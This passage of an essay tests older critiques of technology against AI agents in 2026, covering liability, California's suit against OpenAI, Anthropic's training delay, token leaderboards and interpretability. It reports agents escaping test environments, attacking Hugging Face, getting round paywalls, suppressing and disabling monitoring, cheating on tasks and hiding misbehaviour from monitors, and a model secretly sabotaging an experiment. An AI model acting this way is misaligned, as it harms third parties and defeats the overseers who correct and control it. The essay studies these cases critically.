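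Calling something an agent doesn't have to excuse anyone either. A delivery driver is an agent in every sense, but the employer usually has to pay if the driver hits a parked car on the job. Both can be responsible under the law, although companies would like people to believe that only one party can be at a time, because the excuse depends on it. The case for holding companies liable is even stronger with AI, because an AI agent has no money to pay for the damage.

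Rehak also warns that the word "agent" distracts people from the organisations behind a system. He argues that a chatbot can't lie because it doesn't know what is true, so people should take complaints about false statements to the company. The advice is good even if he is wrong about what models know, because an organisation can answer a complaint, change its product and pay compensation whether or not the product had an aim.

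### What nobody ordered

The harder cases are those in which an agent did something nobody told it to do. In a passage Winner quotes, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that someone who sets up an evolving program may not understand its limits, and therefore deserves neither full credit nor full responsibility for the results. Winner asked what would then stop such a program from "developing a lethal edge".

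Minsky's argument confuses not knowing which harm will occur with not knowing that harm is likely. Someone who keeps a tiger knows that tigers bite, even without knowing whom this one will bite. A developer may likewise have good reason to expect that some agent will break into a website, without knowing which website. A break-in becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. To use invented numbers, if each of 30,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of getting out of its test environment, the chance that at least one got out would be 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. The developer should therefore plan for an escape, even without being able to predict which agent will escape.

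Responsibility for foreseeable conduct therefore covers many of the incidents people cite as evidence of machine autonomy. An agent that gets round a paywall to finish its task does something nobody ordered, but by late 2026 every serious developer had heard of agents doing such things. More conduct also becomes foreseeable over time. Few people could have predicted that an Anthropic model would start writing notes to a reviewer its task hadn't mentioned, but a developer whose model did the same thing next year would have less of an excuse.

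People cannot always be held to account for what an agent does. An agent can behave in a way that is new to everyone. Several companies' agents can also together cause harm that none would have caused alone, so that each company foresees only its own harmless part. And some people who run an agent on a downloaded model could never pay for the damage it does. Courts could deal with some of these cases by making developers pay however careful they were, as many legal systems do with the keepers of dangerous animals.

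All this concerns who should answer for an agent's conduct. It doesn't establish that anyone controlled the agent while it acted, because people can be responsible for things they don't control, as the keeper is responsible for the tiger because nobody can reason with it.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

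*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. Xinhua adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. How strongly these incidents support the claim of foreseeability depends partly on how many happened before July. They bear more directly on the state's other main claim, that OpenAI misled the public about safety.

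The complaint doesn't follow Timaite and Castelle's or Rehak's advice about language. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Bonta's description of models that ignore instructions, "cheat on tasks" and try to hide their misbehaviour from monitors. Bonta uses the vocabulary of the agent reading to blame the company. The worse the models' conduct, the more reckless OpenAI looks for training and testing them without better safeguards. If the state wins on these grounds, the idea that talk of agents lets companies escape responsibility will look much weaker, at least where a government is willing to sue.

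OpenAI's reply can also support either side. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. If every lab had identified the problem before July, the attack was easier to foresee. But if every lab has the same problem, managers from another lab might not have done much better, which is roughly what Ellul would have expected. These points are compatible because a court mostly asks whether the defendant should have acted differently, while Ellul's claim is about whether someone else would have done so.

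A lawsuit also requires information, and the two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has provided. The state alleges in its complaint that the company thwarted its investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. If the state's allegation is true, people still stand behind the machine but are trying to avoid scrutiny.

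The other remedies California wants matter more than the fines. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might reach a much larger figure by counting differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and it wants a judge to order the company to stop them, which makes sense only if somebody at OpenAI can carry out the order.

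Boone mentions an allegation that makes this less certain. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Managers can obey a court order to supervise their agents only if the supervision works. They could still stop running the agents, though, so the allegation casts more doubt on OpenAI's ability to steer its agents than on its ability to stop them.

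### Stopping a machine and stopping a field

People in charge sometimes fail to stop a system because they wrongly believe it can't be stopped. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise for war on two fronts. Later that day his ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France out of the fighting, and the Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the attack in the west. Moltke replied that it couldn't be done. Just one of the army's forty corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and the arrangements had taken a year to work out. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman and notes her evidence that the army could have halted the plan. The decision was still the Kaiser's, but he couldn't stop the plan because he didn't know enough to challenge Moltke.

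An AI company's managers have a simpler decision, since they can delay training a model without redirecting a million soldiers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but continued smaller-scale research.

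Anthropic slowed down even though it has strong competitors and no accident or court order forced it to. This is a fairly good counterexample to the claim that whoever is in charge must follow the system's course. Ellul could answer that six weeks is a small deviation, and a company that gave up frontier models would be a much better counterexample.

But the delay gave Anthropic little control over the field. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay. The estimate comes from a model of the future, so it could be well off, but such a small effect is plausible.

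Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability on days 300, 303 and 340 (these dates are invented too). The field reaches it on day 300, when the first company does.

| Who delays by 42 days | When the field gets there | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 300 | 0 |
| Only the first company | Day 303 | 3 |
| Only the second company | Day 300 | 0 |
| The first and the second | Day 340 | 40 |
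| All three | Day 342 | 42 |

If the first company held back alone, it would postpone the danger by three days, and the second company alone wouldn't postpone it at all. If they agreed to hold back together, they would postpone it by forty days. A manager at either company could truthfully say that holding back alone would make almost no difference. Competitive pressure makes such an agreement difficult, but even without that pressure, a company willing to delay can't move the date far on its own when another is close behind.

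A government can make a company stop offering an AI model without the company's agreement. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government had no licensing system for AI, and an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal is good evidence that people can still switch off an AI product after companies have come to rely on it.

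The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July, which makes the episode weaker evidence that the government can steer AI. If officials got Anthropic to change something in return, they influenced the technology's course. If they gave way because too many customers wanted the models back, the episode fits Ellul's account. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that in early November the government was still refusing to explain how its framework worked. Melman would have pointed out that people are still in control even when they act in secret, but the public has little say in what they decide.

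The order also applied to only one company's products. Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from training the next one. Washington can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it has much less power over a laboratory in China than over one in San Francisco. To delay the whole field by six weeks, several governments would have to impose the delay on all the leading companies and be able to check that they complied. No such rule exists as of early December 2026.

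## Which of the critics' insights survive?

No one acting alone can slow the whole field of AI. The old critics are also finding new readers. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls for a return to Winner. He observes that nearly every influential American who talks about AI, from Senator Bernie Sanders to the scientists who build it, describes it as a force acting on people from outside. Most academic specialists, by contrast, believe that societies shape their technologies. Winner complained about this gap some 25 years ago. He thought the specialists' theories helped people study the past but didn't help them make choices in the present.

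A widespread belief can be false and still have effects. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might soon be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which set out to beat a German effort that, as Zachary notes, achieved little. So it matters which of the critics' claims are true, and some can be true even if others are false.

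### Reverse adaptation

Winner thought that large technical systems often involve reverse adaptation, his term for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People usually imagine that they pick a tool to suit their end and judge the result by that same end. Under reverse adaptation, they still want things and make decisions, but they have come to want what the system is good at producing.

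One of his cases is the American college entrance exam. Computers scored the papers, so the exam could test only what a pupil could express in four hours by filling in squares with a pencil. Schools taught what the exam tested, and people began to worry that pupils were losing basic writing skills. An official of the testing organisation said that teachers expected schools to stop valuing writing unless the exam included it. Nobody had decided that writing was unimportant, but education had changed to fit an exam that was meant to measure it.

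Winner found the same pattern in organisations. After the Moon landings, NASA looked for new missions that would keep its people and equipment together. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. The power companies are a weaker example, because their owners had always wanted to sell more electricity, and it was their customers' wants that changed. Winner admitted that people's wants have always depended on what is available, but thought that companies now shaped them far more deliberately.

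In 2026 several technology companies repeated the history of the exam. They wanted staff to find good uses for AI and began counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a leaderboard at Meta that ranked about 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. It recorded more than 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Fortune (2026) puts the top user at 281 billion, 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

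Amazon's staff ran its AI tool on trivial tasks for the same reason. The company had told them token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected managers were looking anyway. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* mentions an engineer at Microsoft who just wanted to avoid being seen using too few tokens and had no interest in topping the leaderboard.

Agents make this kind of gaming easier. A pupil who practises multiple-choice questions loses time that could have gone into writing, but an engineer can leave an agent using up tokens and get on with real work. The employer pays for those tokens, which is probably why the episode was short. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, reports that the companies soon scrapped the tracking. Uber, which had spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, limited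 each employee to $1,500 a month.

Winner, summarising Ellul, wrote that once people's ends have adjusted like this, only "an extraordinary act of will" can reopen the question. In this case a large bill was enough to make the companies reopen it, because they still wanted profit and could see that the token counts weren't producing it. A school had no comparable way to notice that its pupils wrote badly.

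But the companies' critics mostly proposed a better measure. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells a coding agent, advised employers to rank people by output. Rogelberg also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 employees, in which 42% said that regular use of AI saved them about eight hours a week, and 66% said they had received little or no guidance on how to use the time saved. This fits Ellul's view that people's ends grow vague just as their means become most effective.

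A team at OpenAI went further and changed its procedures, and some of its standards, to suit agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's software product, every line of which was written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three engineers, later seven, used it to produce about a million lines in five months, which Lopopolo estimates is a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

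The agents could use only what was in the project's files, so the team wrote down decisions that people would normally have left in chat threads or in their heads. The team favoured older, plainer technologies because agents handle them better. It also set strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which, something teams usually put off until they have hundreds of engineers. It accepted that people might dislike the style of the code, as long as the code was correct, maintainable and readable by future agents.

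The team's code review changed the most. People may review a change before it goes in, but they don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing because of the volume of code. The project took in about 1,500 changes, averaging roughly 670 lines each, and each engineer was responsible for 3.5 a day. An engineer who could carefully read 300 lines an hour would have needed nearly eight hours a day to read everything. Lopopolo admits that the team's relaxed approach would be irresponsible in a slower project, but thinks it is often right in this one because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive."

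In an essay on Ellul for Commonweal, the philosopher Nolen Gertz argues that machines have subordinated people in a mundane way, because they keep breaking down and somebody has to look after them. At first, Lopopolo's team did spend every Friday cleaning up the agents' bad code. Then it wrote down its preferences as rules and had agents do the cleanup by enforcing them. This gave the engineers back a fifth of their week and removed one of the last occasions when a person had to look closely at the code.

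Not all of this is reverse adaptation. Rearranging files for an agent is like laying roads for cars, which Winner would have put under the technological imperative. The change to reviewing is closer to reverse adaptation, because many engineers would have said that good work includes having a person understand each change. The team gave this up because the agents produced changes too fast for people to review them all. But the team still wanted a product that worked, and hundreds of colleagues used it. The team had chosen to ban handwritten code as an experiment, and could return to full review by asking for fewer changes. Returning would be harder for a company whose competitors had all stopped reviewing.

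Winner's idea holds up well, except that he made the process sound harder to reverse than it is. People can reverse it if they still have an independent way to judge the results and the harm falls on somebody who can change the policy.

### Complexity and the loss of agency

Winner thought that as systems grow, responsibility becomes so diffuse that something terrible can happen without anyone seeming to have done it. He wrote that complex systems provide "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". Computers made the problem worse by hiding transactions that clerks once carried out in plain view.

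His best example of an organisation that couldn't follow its own actions is the American bombing of North Vietnam. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Military intelligence had carefully counted the bridges, roads and railway lines that the bombs destroyed, but hadn't related those counts to the enemy's ability or will to fight, so everyone could do their job accurately without knowing whether the policy was working.

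The example is less hopeless than Winner suggests, since a group of analysts with access to the records did work out that the bombing was failing. But the campaign went on for another two years, so ignorance was only part of the problem.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needs to understand the whole system. He thought a government does well if each agency takes small steps and looks after the interests it is responsible for, because some other agency will usually look after whatever it neglects. Winner asked why these small steps should add up to anything good. Lindblom's answer depended on the steps being small and some of them being slow. Lopopolo's team works on a similar principle at a much higher speed. This works because the team can reverse a bad change to its own software in minutes, but nobody can reverse a break-in at another company.

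AI agents are easier to investigate than the clerks and colonels in Winner's examples because they leave a written record of almost everything they do, often including their reasoning. The panel that studied the Pentagon often couldn't trace a decision, but the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could read the excuse one agent wrote before carrying on, which is evidence investigators seldom have.

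The investigators also had far more evidence than they could read. Even if Wijk and colleagues had divided the messages among themselves and worked eight hours a day, they would have had only about seven seconds for each. They therefore relied on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Winner had looked for tools that could bring scattered knowledge together, including artificial intelligence, and found none that worked in practice. Agents that read records are the first serious candidate, but people who rely on them are trusting one set of agents to report on another and can check only a sample.

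A record may also mislead. Axios reports that researchers at Google DeepMind are looking for gaps between the reasoning a model writes down and what happens inside it, which suggests they don't take the written reasoning at face value. The company also owns the records and may not want to hand them over, as California alleges of OpenAI.

An agent's record covers what the agent did, but it usually doesn't show who decided to run tens of thousands of agents at once, who thought they were isolated from one another, or who should have checked. Those answers are in meetings, emails and people's memories, where they have always been hard to find. A company that replaces its staff with agents may have excellent records of every action and still be no better able to establish who was responsible.

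Winner valued responsibility partly because it restrains people before they act. A record can restrain an agent only if a person or another program reads it in time to step in. So although agents make it easier to find out what happened, which Winner did not expect, they don't by themselves make it easier to hold anyone responsible.

### What makers know about what they make

In 1977, Winner doubted that people know best what they have made. The obvious reply was that experts could divide the knowledge among themselves. For example, every part of a power station had somebody who knew what it was for.

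Nobody fully understands how a large AI model works. Its developers choose the general design, the data and the training method. Training then gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and no engineer decides what any of those numbers does. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made the same comparison to Quanta Magazine (2025), saying that a gardener can plant, water and weed, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

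In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called our ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is true of machines, but not of everything people make. People can evidently control things they don't understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and breeders produce good sheepdogs without understanding a dog's brain.

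They do it by relying on long experience with things that hardly change. This year's puppies are much like last year's, but a new AI model can differ a lot from the one before it and may be on sale for only a few months. Developers can test how a model behaves, but testing works badly if the model might be deceiving them. Amodei compares testing such a model to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

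Researchers have made real progress in looking inside AI models. They first studied single neurons, the basic units of a model, but most responded to many unrelated things, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. They then found a way to pick out combinations of neurons that correspond to a single concept, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic identified more than 30 million such combinations in one medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of the total at most.

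The researchers can also follow some short chains of reasoning. When a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the concept of Dallas activates the concept of Texas, which helps produce the answer, Austin. In another experiment, one team secretly gave a model a bad habit, such as exploiting loopholes, and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of these tools, but those teams knew there was something to find.

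Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability methods would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the approach will probably never work because complex systems can't easily be reduced to simple mechanisms. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues against building such systems, puts the progress so far at less than a thousandth of what engineers know about an ordinary machine, though it acknowledges that nobody calculated this figure.

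The models have meanwhile kept improving. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, wrote in a passage quoted by Axios that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard". He thought researchers would need new techniques to keep up, perhaps based on interpretability.

Winner's doubt about makers' knowledge is therefore stronger now than when he raised it.

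### Frankenstein's problem

Winner ended his book with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which he thought most people knew only from bad films. In the familiar film version, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake, and the monster wakes up violent. The novel has no criminal brain. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs out of the room. The creature follows him to his bedroom, smiles and tries to speak. Victor flees again, spends the night in the courtyard and leaves in the morning without providing for the creature, which is still harmless.

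They don't meet again for two years. By then the creature has learned to speak by listening to a family in a cottage, has read *Paradise Lost*, and has discovered from Victor's diary who made him. He terrifies people wherever he goes. He offers his maker a bargain: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine". He wants a companion, and Victor agrees to make one. Halfway through, Victor realizes that she won't have agreed to the bargain and may refuse to keep it, so he tears her to pieces. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's bride.

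Winner faults Victor for making something powerful and then doing nothing to provide for its place among people. Victor first believed that his creation would be perfect and later that it was a disaster he could do nothing about, and each belief gave him an excuse not to look after it. Winner thought modern societies treat their technologies the same way. People want to have a thing and forget how it works, so they build it, enjoy it and are surprised when it rearranges their lives.

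Frankenstein was an odd choice of story for Winner, who had dismissed machines that come to life as a mistake of vulgar science fiction. The creature has a will, and he can explain what he wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it. Winner used him to stand for motorways and power networks, which have no will and can't explain anything. The comparison fits AI agents better, especially Victor's fear that the second creature might not behave like the first. Google's models cheat at very different rates, which suggests that a developer who tests one model learns only a little about the next.

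In other ways the story fits badly. The creature turns violent because people have treated him cruelly, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their work would be graded, and nothing suggests that they resented OpenAI. The film that Winner despised is partly right about AI, because Anthropic's experimental score-seeking model already had its fault when training ended, much like the stolen brain in the film.

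AI companies haven't abandoned their creations, either. Axios reports that every leading laboratory has a team that investigates what its own AI is doing, and that after the attack OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security. But Winner also wanted people to decide what place a technology would have in their common life before they came to depend on it. Much less of that has happened. Axios notes that in the United States the companies themselves mostly decide when to report worrying behaviour.

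Winner's advice is also in tension with his warning about reverse adaptation, because giving a new creation a place in the world means changing some of the world to suit it. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI looked after its agents with clear instructions, firm limits and regular cleaning, and to do so it reorganized its own work around them. Winner could reply that it matters whether people choose such changes openly and in advance or discover them afterwards. Lopopolo's team did choose them, but most people whose employers bring in agents won't be asked whether they want to change how they work.

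His reading of *Frankenstein* survives as an account of what makers owe the rest of the world, but we also need the criminal brain to explain why a creation does harm.

### The other claims

The technological imperative holds, since agents need data centres, electricity and orderly files.

Ellul's claim about missing feedback needs amending, because agents can now do some of the work that he thought only people could do.

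The claim that technology isn't neutral is more plainly true than before. A developer who trains a model to refuse some requests and carry out others builds a preference into it, and that preference is present wherever the model is used.

The claim that the master is redundant is false of individual companies and governments, since Anthropic delayed its own training and Washington withdrew two models from sale. It is closer to true of the field as a whole. In 2025 Amodei wrote of AI's progress that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and no one yet has a way to slow or stop every company at once.

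Ellul and Kateb dismissed the idea that machines could have aims as science fiction, and they were right about the machines of their time. But the dismissal fails for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly sabotaged a simulated experiment.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse adaptation: people's ends change to fit their means | Needs amendment | It still happens, but companies dropped token leaderboards within months |
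| Complexity: responsibility thins out as systems grow | Needs amendment | Agents' records help investigators trace actions, but not the people who should answer for them |
| Makers don't fully know what they make | Holds, more strongly than in 1977 | No expert can explain what each part of a large AI model does |
| Frankenstein: the fault lies in abandoning the creation | Needs amendment | Neglect does harm, but training can produce bad aims before release |
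| Technological imperative: a technology demands changes around it | Holds | Agents work well only where people have prepared the ground |
| Missing feedback: the system can't learn about its own effects | Needs amendment | Agents can gather and connect the information, but may have no power to act on it |
| Technology isn't neutral | Holds | Developers now train preferences into the product |
| The master is redundant | Fails for single companies, partly holds for the field | One company can stop, but its rivals carry on |
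| Machines with aims belong in science fiction | Fails | Some agents have pursued aims against explicit instructions |
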